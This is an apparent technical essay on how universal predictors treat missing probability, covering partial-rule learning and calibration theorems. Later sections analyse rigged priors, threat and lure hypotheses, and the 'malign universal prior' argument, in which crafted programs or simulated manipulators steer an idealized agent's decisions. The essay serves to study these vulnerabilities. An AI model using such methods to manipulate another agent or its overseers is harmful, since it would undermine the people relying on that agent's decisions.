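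The other candidate is to assume that the missing probability goes wherever it most increases the predictor's loss. In the three-program example, the probability that the next bit is 0 lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Under log loss, the safest prediction is one half, which has an expected loss of 1 bit whatever the true probability is. Solomonoff's 0.6 has an expected loss of about 1.15 bits if the true probability is 0.3. If applied at every step, though, this rule would fail on the copying problem much as an even split does, because it gives the wrong bit a substantial probability wherever the missing probability stays large.

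A better-justified normalization would therefore need a reason to transfer weight from programs that no longer predict to those that still do, and that reason would have to hold even when very few programs are left. The normalization would also have to keep the selected-bits result, which rules out simple caution. Like M_norm, it could not be approximated from below.

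## Learning partial rules with a completed predictor, 2017 to 2026

M_norm learns the copying rule on every sequence that obeys it, but its total error can be infinite. It is not known whether M_norm learns rules that give only probabilities. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, later constructed a forecaster that learns every partial rule on a given list. Kusum (2026) proved that a universal predictor completed with a reflective oracle also learns partial rules, and proved an upper bound on its total error.

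### Incomplete models

Kosoy calls a partial rule an incomplete model and defines it as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution under which the even bits are copies, with no restriction on the odd bits. A model can also restrict a probability without fixing it. In one of her examples, a noisy sensor with readings 0, 1 and 2 gives a random reading 30% of the time, so each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1.

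Her theorem shows that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts approach, with probability one, every model on the list that the true source satisfies, even if there are several. The source need not be computable, and an adversary who sees the forecasts may control whatever the models leave open. The theorem uses a measure of distance to a model that gives less weight to the distant future, so for the copying rule, the forecasts become reliable for any fixed number of steps ahead, but not necessarily for the whole future at once.

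The forecaster works like the market in logical induction. Its forecasts are prices, and a list of gamblers bet against them. A fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot profit, whatever happens next, so no gambler with limited debts can make an unlimited profit. For each model, Kosoy adds gamblers whose bets have a positive expected profit if the source satisfies the model and the forecast does not.

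For the copying rule, one such gambler could buy a share that pays 1 if the next even bit is a copy. It buys a full share when the price is below 0.98, and less as the price rises to 0.99. On a sequence that obeys the rule, every full share earns more than 0.02. Infinitely many full shares would earn unlimited profit, so the price can be below 0.98 only finitely often.

The theorem applies to a forecaster built for the purpose, not to Solomonoff's. It does not limit how many bad forecasts come before the good ones, and it does not address how much computation the forecaster needs.

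### Experts that sleep

If we only want to predict the next symbol, the copying rule is a sleeping expert that makes no prediction at odd positions. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, describe a simple way to include such experts in a mixture, which they credit to *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009). The method gives each sleeping expert the same prediction as the whole mixture. This defines the mixture's prediction partly in terms of itself, but the equation has exactly one solution, the weighted average of the awake experts' predictions.

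In the three-program example, treating the silent program C as asleep gives 0 a probability of 0.6, the same as under Solomonoff normalization. If the next bit is 0, normalization reduces C's weight to zero, but a sleeping C keeps its weight of 0.5 and can make predictions later.

A mixture can learn the copying rule as follows. Suppose an expert for the even bits starts with weight 1/1024 and a fair coin has the rest. At odd positions the expert sleeps and its weight stays the same. At each even position the expert gives the correct bit probability 1 and the coin gives it 1/2, so the expert's weight relative to the coin's doubles. After ten even bits the two weights are about equal, and the mixture gives the next copy a probability of about 0.75. Koolen and colleagues show more generally that, over the steps at which an expert is awake, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the expert's by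 at most −log₂ of the expert's starting weight, which is 10 bits here.

### A hypothesis that copies the predictor

Kusum applies this idea to the completed universal predictor, ξ. For the copying rule, her method gives a hypothesis ν that assigns probability one to the copy at every even position and the same probabilities as ξ at every odd position.

This hypothesis belongs to the class that ξ dominates, because the class contains every measure that a machine can compute from ξ's predictions. So for every string x,

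ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−(K + C)) · ν(x),

where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule. The constant C depends on the predictor but not on the rule.

On a sequence that obeys the rule, the two hypotheses give the odd bits the same probabilities, so these cancel when we divide ν(x) by ξ(x). Since ν gives every even bit probability one, the inequality implies that the product of ξ's probabilities for the even bits is at least 2^(−(K + C)). ξ's total log loss on the even bits is therefore at most K + C bits, however long the sequence and whatever the odd bits are.

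Suppose K + C is 100. Each time ξ gives the wrong bit a probability of one half or more, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. It can give the wrong bit a probability above 0.1 at most 657 times. These errors may come late in the sequence, because the bound limits only their number.

The probabilities that ξ gives to the wrong even bits sum to at most (K + C) ln 2, or about 69 in this case. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for a bound of this kind for M_norm, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that this is impossible. Because the sum is finite, ξ also comes to give high probability to the rule as a whole. The product of its probabilities for the correct even bits from a given point onward tends to one as that point moves later, whereas for M_norm this product can be zero from every starting point.

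### Why M and M_norm do not dominate their copies

M does not dominate the corresponding hypothesis built from its own predictions. If it did, it would learn the copying rule on every sequence that obeys the rule, which it does not. M_norm does not dominate its own version of the hypothesis either, because its total error would then be finite, and it is not.

For M, the obstacle is the division by M(x) in each prediction, which can put a hypothesis that copies M's predictions outside M's class.

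The same obstacle arises when we mix completed hypotheses using weights whose sums an algorithm can approximate only from below. Wyeth and colleagues avoid it with a machine that divides by its own completed probability for the history. The machine obtains its own code and queries the oracle about it to find the divisor to any desired precision without running itself.

For example, suppose the weighted sum of the hypotheses is 0.5 for the string 0 and 0.3 for the string 1. The missing 0.2 comes from weights that add up to less than one, and the oracle might assign 0.15 of it to 0 and 0.05 to 1. The completed probability of 0 is then 0.65. If the weighted sum is 0.4 for 00 and 0.1 for 01, then after a 0 the machine outputs another 0 with probability 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62, and a 1 with probability 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15. The oracle assigns the remaining 0.23.

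The completed probability of 00 is therefore at least 0.65 × 0.4/0.65 = 0.4, which is its probability under the weighted sum. The same bound holds for every string, so the completed machine dominates every hypothesis in the mixture. It may not be an exact weighted average of them, and Wyeth and colleagues note that it may not divide the missing probability in Solomonoff's proportions.

### Rules that give a range of probabilities

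Kusum's main theorem covers rules that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. An algorithm must be able to compute both limits after every history. Where the rule makes no prediction, the limits are 0 and 1. The source can be any distribution whose next-bit probabilities stay within the limits, including one that no machine can compute.

The comparison hypothesis ν now uses ξ's prediction if it is within the limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. As before, ν belongs to the class, so the sum of ln(ν's probability/ξ's probability) over the bits that occur is at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes both limits.

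Next, take the expected value under the true source μ. Write d(p, q) for the relative entropy between two next-bit predictions. The expected value of each term is

d(μ, ξ) − d(μ, ν).

Since μ is within the limits and ν is at the limit nearest to ξ, going from ξ to ν moves towards μ. Kusum shows that this difference is always at least d(ν, ξ), which is at least twice the squared distance between ν and ξ.

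Suppose the rule requires a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the true probability is 0.7, and ξ predicts 0.3. Then ν predicts 0.6. The relative entropy between the true probability and the prediction is about 0.339 for ξ and 0.022 for ν, a difference of about 0.317. This is more than d(ν, ξ), which is about 0.192, and that is more than twice the squared distance between ν and ξ, which is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

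Adding up all the steps gives the theorem:

expected total of (distance from ξ's prediction to the permitted range)² ≤ (K + C) ln 2 / 2.

If K + C is 100, the limit is about 34.66. A prediction that misses the range by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such misses over the infinite sequence is at most about 3,466. With probability one, the total is finite and the distance therefore tends to zero.

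### Fixed rules, random rules and longer forecasts

For a rule that predicts some bits with certainty, both limits equal the predicted bit. Any sequence that obeys the rule then counts as a possible source that produces that sequence with probability one. The theorem therefore applies to every such sequence and gives the selected-bits result that M_norm also satisfies.

For a random rule, such as a 90% chance that each even bit is a copy, both limits equal the stated probability. ξ's predictions then converge to that probability at the positions the rule covers, except on a set of sequences that the source produces with probability zero. Some exceptions are unavoidable, because a source with a 90% chance of copying could copy every time, and on that sequence ξ's predicted probability of a copy approaches 100% instead of 90%.

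The rule must be computable everywhere, including whether it makes a prediction. Otherwise a machine could not tell when to follow the rule and when to copy ξ. Kusum's theorem therefore does not cover a rule that runs forever at every position except those corresponding to programs that halt, where it correctly predicts a 1.

Limits on the next bit also cannot express every partial rule. Suppose that at every odd position, the next two bits will be equal with probability at least 0.9. This says nothing about the first of the two bits, and the requirement for the second is an average over both values of the first. Kusum extends the theorem to events that concern the next m bits. Forecasts made one step apart then overlap, so she divides the positions into m series of separate blocks and builds a comparison hypothesis for each series. The bound becomes

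m · (K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2 / 2,

where K now includes the description of the events and of m. If K + C is again 100 and the forecasts cover ten bits, the expected number of misses above 0.1 is at most about 36,000. Kosoy's theorem allows more general sets of distributions but does not give a comparable limit.

### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Kusum proves that ξ has a form of this property on every infinite sequence.

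The proof uses another comparison hypothesis, which adjusts ξ's predictions slightly. If ξ gives a 1 probability p, the hypothesis multiplies the probability of each outcome x, which is 0 or 1, by

1 + y · w(p) · (x − p).

The number y sets the size and direction of the adjustment, and the weight w(p), between 0 and 1, selects which predictions to adjust. The adjusted probabilities still add up to 1.

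Suppose that ξ repeatedly predicts a 1 with probability 0.7, but a 1 follows only 60% of the time. With y = −1/2 and a weight of one, the adjusted prediction is 0.595, which lowers the log loss by an average of about 0.0325 bits per prediction. If K + C is 100 for this hypothesis, the total log loss of ξ can exceed that of the hypothesis by at most 100 bits. Assuming that the hypothesis leaves all other predictions unchanged, the frequency must therefore move away from 60% within about 3,100 such predictions.

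Smaller errors take longer to rule out. If the selected predictions have total weight W, the weighted average difference between outcomes and predictions is at most

y + (K + C) ln 2 / (yW)

in either direction, for any positive y up to one half, where K covers both the upward and the downward adjustment. With y = 0.01 and K + C = 100, this falls to 0.02 when W reaches about 700,000. Since y can be as small as we like, the average difference tends to zero whenever W grows without limit.

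To check calibration in a range such as 0.6 to 0.7, we give weight only to predictions inside it. The weight must fall gradually near the ends, because a machine that can only approximate ξ's prediction may never determine whether that prediction is exactly 0.6 or slightly above. If the total weight is infinite, the weighted frequency of 1s gets arbitrarily close to the range.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved related results for logical inductors. One shows only that the average error repeatedly returns close to zero, and another shows that it converges if the true answers arrive in a suitable way. Kusum gets convergence without such a condition because each bit arrives before the next prediction.

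Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A forecaster that always predicts one half is calibrated on the sequence 010101… but misses the pattern. The theorem on partial rules ensures that ξ learns this pattern.

### Finding every hypothesis in the predictions

The bounds above depend on the length of the shortest description of a hypothesis when we already have ξ's predictions. This could in principle differ greatly from the length of its shortest description with an oracle machine. Kusum constructs another universal predictor for which the two lengths differ by at most a constant.

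She stores the hypotheses' predictions in places that hardly affect the data. The histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on each contain a single 0, at the end, and any infinite sequence starts with at most one of them. She assigns a different one to each pair of a hypothesis and a history. If the hypothesis predicts a 1 with probability p after the history in its pair, the new predictor predicts a 1 with probability (1 + p)/3 after the assigned history. For example, it stores 0.6 as about 0.533, which we recover by multiplying by three and subtracting one.

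The new predictor differs from ξ in at most one prediction along any sequence. It gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ gives it, so it adds at most about 1.6 bits of log loss. Kusum leaves open whether ξ's original predictions also suffice to compute every hypothesis in the class.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table compares what the predictors guarantee for a computable rule that covers infinitely many positions of a sequence.

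| Predictor | Learns fixed rules on every sequence | Total error on a fixed rule | Learns random rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | No | Infinite on some sequences | No |
| M_norm | Yes | Infinite on some sequences, though the squared errors have a finite sum | Unknown |
| Kosoy's forecaster, if the rule is on its list | Yes | No limit given | Yes, with probability one |
| ξ | Yes | At most (K + C) ln 2 | Yes, with probability one and a limit on the expected squared error |

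Only ξ requires a reflective oracle. With a limit computable oracle, ξ is limit computable, as M_norm is, but it also depends on which oracle we choose.

Kusum's theorems hold for every fixed reflective oracle because the proofs don't depend on how the oracle completes silent programs. Suppose half of ξ's weight is on a silent program whose completion breaks the copying rule at the next even bit. If the sequence obeys the rule, ξ loses about one bit and the program's weight drops to zero. The oracle could complete other silent programs to break the rule later, but these losses total at most K + C bits.

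An arbitrary completion therefore does not prevent ξ from learning a partial rule. It can still affect how soon ξ learns the rule, and C may depend on the oracle because C depends on the predictor. The completion can also have a lasting effect on predictions of the bits that no rule covers. If a computable source generates the whole sequence, the predictions under any two oracles converge to the same probabilities. But if the odd bits are arbitrary, none of these theorems implies that the two predictors will agree on them, even though both are calibrated.

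## Hypotheses built to exploit the missing probability

A universal predictor gives weight to programs that match all past data and then make a false prediction about one important decision. Dominance limits how many such errors the predictor can make, but not when it makes them, and it does not limit false predictions about untried actions. A designer could try to influence an agent through such predictions, and the rule for missing probability determines which designs succeed.

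### Rigging the universal machine

Changing the universal machine changes the error bounds for prediction by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no comparable guarantee for AIXI's behaviour.

Choose any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. Let M be AIXI's usual mixture, and build an environment ν that gives the same percepts as M while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Now mix the two:

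R = ½ν + (ε/2)M.

R is still a universal mixture, because it gives every environment some positive weight.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. While the agent follows the policy, ν and M make the same predictions, so ν keeps about 99% of the weight however much data arrives. Departing from the policy is worth at most 0.0099, so the agent keeps following it as long as the policy's value under M is more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call R a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still cited R in 2025 as a notable example of a bad universal prior.

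The rigging does little harm to prediction. R gives every string at least 0.005 times the probability M gives it, so its total log loss exceeds M's by at most 7.6 bits. But with a small enough ε, AIXI performs almost exactly the same as the chosen policy in every environment, even if that policy is bad.

Leike and Hutter prove this with the missing probability left unassigned, and they attach no importance to what that probability means. A short calculation extends the result to the other rules. After a departure, ν keeps printing zeros. Normalizing or completing the mixture at each step can only raise a percept's probability, so the zeros still have a probability of at least 99% and the departure is still worth at most 0.0099. Neither rule can lower the value of obeying, because no reward is negative. The worst-case rule gives the same values as leaving the missing probability unassigned,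 because 0 is a possible reward.

The other example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Each program starts with m random bits, which determine which of the agent's actions are reversed before the rest of the program reads them. Averaged over these bits, the percepts no longer depend on the actions, so every policy has the same value. The unassigned probability doesn't depend on the actions either, so normalization and the worst-case rule leave the policies tied. A completion could break the tie by assigning the missing probability differently after different actions, and that assignment would then be the agent's only basis for choosing.

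### A threat to fall silent

The rules do differ if the threat in a hypothesis is that it will produce no percept. The next two examples are calculated from the rules' definitions and are not published results.

An agent makes one decision, with rewards between 0 and 1. All its hypotheses assign a reward of 0.6 to action b. Hypotheses with 70% of the weight assign a reward of 0.8 to action a. A single hypothesis holds the other 30%, and it produces no further output if the agent takes a. The last two columns show the effect of subtracting 1 from every possible reward, which lowers the value of b to −0.4.

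| Treatment of the gap | Value of a | Choice | Value of a after subtracting 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unassigned | 0.56 | b | −0.14 | a |
| Solomonoff normalization | 0.8 | a | −0.2 | a |
| Completion | 0.56 to 0.86 | Either | −0.44 to −0.14 | Either |
| Worst case | 0.56 | b | −0.44 | b |

The threat works if the missing probability stays unassigned or the agent assumes the worst about it. An agent that normalizes ignores the threat. An agent that uses a completion takes action a if the completion gives the silent hypothesis a reward above about 0.13.

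As in the cliff example, subtracting 1 from the rewards reverses the choice only when the missing probability is left unassigned, because producing no output then counts as a reward of 0, the highest possible.

Normalization offers little protection against a deliberately designed hypothesis. With only a few extra bits, the designer can make the hypothesis print the lowest reward where it would have stopped. No probability is then missing, and a is worth 0.56 under all four rules, or −0.44 after the subtraction. The agent chooses b in every case. Normalization removes only threats from programs that happen to stop printing, or that would lose too much weight by continuing.

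### A promise with no competing predictions

Normalization can also give extra influence to a hypothesis that keeps printing when others stop. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.9 under every hypothesis. After a second action, hypotheses with 99% of the weight stop printing, and one with the remaining 1% predicts a reward of 1.

The second action is worth 0.01 if the gap is left unassigned, and the worst-case rule gives the same value. Normalization raises the value to 1, so the agent takes the lure. A completion can set the value anywhere from 0.01 to 1, and the agent takes the lure if the reward supplied for the silent hypotheses is above about 0.9. With these rewards, only normalization always makes the agent take the lure.

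Under normalization, a lure's success depends on its share of the weight held by hypotheses that still make a prediction. Even a lure with a weight of one in a trillion would succeed if every other hypothesis stopped producing output. If the others that continue predict 0.5 on average, the lure needs 80% of the remaining weight to give the action a value of 0.9.

In a universal mixture, some other hypothesis always continues to produce output, because for every computable environment that stops, the mixture includes a version that enters a death state instead. If these versions take 7 more bits to describe, their total weight in the example is about 0.0077, the normalized value of the lure falls to 0.56, and the agent refuses it. If they take 20 more bits, the value stays above 0.999 and the agent accepts. The agent's choice therefore depends on how many extra bits the universal machine needs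 to describe these versions, which nobody would normally examine.

The designer of a lure cannot stop other programs from printing, so the attack needs a history after which nearly all of them stop on their own. The data chosen against M showed that such histories exist. Normalizing at a deadline has the same effect because it treats programs that have not yet printed as if they had stopped, so the lure only has to print before the others do.

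### What a threat costs

On a machine that nobody has rigged, adding a threat to a hypothesis reduces its weight because it makes the hypothesis longer. If a hypothesis predicts well and a 30-bit instruction is added to name an action and a punishment, the new hypothesis has about a billionth of the original's weight. In the example with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, a threat needs more than 25% of the total weight to change the decision. If a is worth only 0.61 without the threat, about 1.6% is enough, but a billionth would matter only in a near tie.

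The threat keeps this weight relative to the original as long as the agent avoids the action, just as beliefs about untried fatal actions do. If the threat is that percepts will stop after the action, a single percept after it would refute the threat. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration, or optimism about untested possibilities, can reduce the harm from a bad prior. Exploration is less attractive if silence means death, since the agent might not survive the test.

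Programs that threaten a bad outcome also compete with programs that promise a good one. Wyeth argues in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that M already contains short programs of both kinds, which behave as expected until some simple history h and then produce either the worst or the best possible continuation. When utility is a sum of rewards, these programs can print the lowest or the highest reward forever.

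If describing h and the change of behaviour takes k bits, each hypothesis has about 2^(−k) times the weight of the program it imitates. When rewards are between 0 and 1, giving the two hypotheses equal weight pulls the value of every action slightly towards 0.5.

Programs that stop at h upset this balance. If stopping takes five bits fewer than printing a fixed reward forever, the stopping programs have 32 times as much weight. Suppose that, after some action, the worst and best continuations each have a weight of 0.001, the stopping programs have 0.032, and the remaining hypotheses predict a reward of 0.8. The action is worth about 0.774 if the missing probability is left unassigned and 0.799 after normalization. Leaving it unassigned makes the agent more pessimistic than the printed continuations alone would. Normalization removes that extra pessimism, which is an advantage when nothing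 suggests that stopping means danger.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants of a simulated universe might try to influence universal predictors. A program a few lines long can simulate an entire universe with simple laws. If intelligent life evolves there, its inhabitants may realize that other civilizations use universal predictors, and that those predictors give weight to the universe they live in. They could then try to control the part of their universe that the program prints as output.

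Xu (2020) gave a fuller version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The inhabitants would work out where someone is likely to use the universal prior for an important decision, and make their output match the data seen there. When the decision came, they would change the output to influence it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation they could exploit. People feed a predictor data from a sensor and ask it to predict what a person will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year. If people act on the prediction, a program that has matched every earlier bit could use it to influence them.

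The main disagreement is about description length. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria, and quotes a comparison by the forum commenter Wei Dai. If both universes have the same laws of physics, the two descriptions are:

- the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions, and a pointer to the planet where the predictor's data come from
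- the laws, Adversaria's starting conditions, and a pointer to one of its simulations of Predictoria

Wei Dai argues that the lengths are similar, so if Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, they should far outweigh the real Predictoria. But the pointers are self-delimiting codes, so the sum of 2^(−length) over all of them is at most one, however many simulations there are. Running a trillion simulations can therefore only increase the share of Adversaria's pointers that lead to a simulation, not multiply its weight by a trillion.

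Wyeth first rejected the argument but later accepted part of it because of the pointer to the planet. M's prior doesn't favor data from a decision maker's sensor over data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it takes many bits to pick out the sensor. Adversaria would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, which saves some of those bits. If picking out the sensor directly took 60 bits, and Adversaria's physics and its pointer together took 50, the manipulators would have about a thousand times the weight of the direct hypothesis.

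But the hypothesis must also specify when the manipulators intervene. Wyeth expects them to choose moments with short descriptions, which become rarer as time passes. Fewer than 2,048 moments can be described in ten bits or less, so they make up at most about two in a million of the first billion steps. Each such moment that passes without an intervention rules out the hypotheses that predicted one then. Wyeth concludes that Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in that kind of simulation, though the fear could influence it for many years before then.

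Other obstacles concern Adversaria itself. Its laws must be simple, yet intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because late times take more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must want to influence other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. They also cannot easily observe which part of their universe the program prints, so they may have to guess or spread their efforts over many possible outputs. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

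The error bounds do not rule out exploitation. As a commenter on Wyeth's post points out, a program with its own goals could wait as long as necessary before making a false prediction, or make false predictions only about options the user is unlikely to choose. The user might decide to ignore such programs, but another commenter replies that recognizing them requires beliefs, which come from the same prior.

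No treatment of missing probability defeats this attack, because its programs can print a prediction at every step. The treatment matters only in a variation where the manipulators threaten to switch off their simulation if the user takes action a. Once the simulation is off, the program prints nothing more. This threat has the same form as the one above, so an agent that normalizes ignores it, while one that leaves the missing probability unassigned may give in. A reflective oracle would keep the program in the mixture and supply the predictions it no longer makes.

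Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction, and replaces that part of Christiano's reasoning with something more general. If that is right, we should not expect a better rule for the missing probability to solve the problem. The debate has remained informal. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts from 2018 to April 2025, the latest by Wyeth.

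### Programs that model their target

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a different objection. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can simulate anyone who uses it exactly. The inhabitants of a program can simulate only people who use some computable approximation, and influence over M need not give them influence over that approximation.

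Practical approximations would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of galaxies is slow. A program that simulates someone running that same program faces a further delay, because each level of simulation adds work. By the time the simulation reaches the critical output, the program itself may already have printed it.

A reply in the comments compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals of reliability the government will trust, and exploit them, without simulating the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist accepts that a program might understand its target well enough to steer it without being able to run it, but thinks the argument depends on showing that this is possible.

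Much of this objection does not apply to the completed predictor ξ, because a machine with a reflective oracle can compute ξ's predictions to any precision and so model its target exactly. The property that lets ξ learn partial rules therefore also helps a manipulator.

A hypothesis can copy ξ except at a few chosen moments. Kusum's bound implies that if the copy's description takes 20 bits, including the constant, ξ gives every string at least 2^(−20) times the probability that the copy gives it. Between the chosen moments the copy predicts the same as ξ, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the copy predicts an outcome with certainty at the first chosen moment, ξ must give that outcome a probability of at least about one in a million.

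This influence is small, but correct predictions can increase it quickly. Suppose the copy correctly predicts three outcomes to which ξ gave only a 1% chance each. Its probability for the whole history is then a million times ξ's, so on the fourth occasion the bound forces ξ to give the copy's prediction a probability of at least 95%. If that prediction is false, the copy drops out, but the user may already have acted on it. The copy needs three surprising, correct predictions to gain this much influence, since imitation alone does not increase it.

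M allows a simpler version of this attack. The environment in the dogmatic prior copies M until one moment and then follows a fixed rule forever. A hypothesis that departed for a single step and then resumed copying would in general need M's next-symbol probabilities, which no algorithm can approximate from below. With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can return to copying ξ any number of times.

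### Who picks the oracle

Whoever chooses the completion can also influence the agent's decisions. In a one-step decision with rewards between 0 and 1, that person can change an action's value by at most the weight of the hypotheses that stop producing output after it. That weight is 0.3 in the threat and 0.99 in the lure. The choice can defeat the threat or make the lure succeed, and the agent has no evidence about either until it acts.

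This influence adds nothing to the description length. Suppose a program that loops forever without using the oracle takes 10 bits to describe. Such a program can have any completion, so an oracle can give it the predictions of an elaborate scheme that would take 10,000 bits to write as a program. The looping program keeps its weight of about one in a thousand, while the scheme written as a program would have a weight of 2^(−10,000).

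An agent could reduce this danger by fixing a simple procedure for finding the oracle before anyone knows which decisions the agent will face. The systematic search by Leike and colleagues is one such procedure, but its result can still depend on details that seem harmless. A search that tries the answer 0 first would tend to complete silent programs with strings of 0s. The agent in the example then refuses the lure if a string of 0s encodes a reward of 0, but takes it if the string encodes a reward of 1, because the lure is then worth 1.
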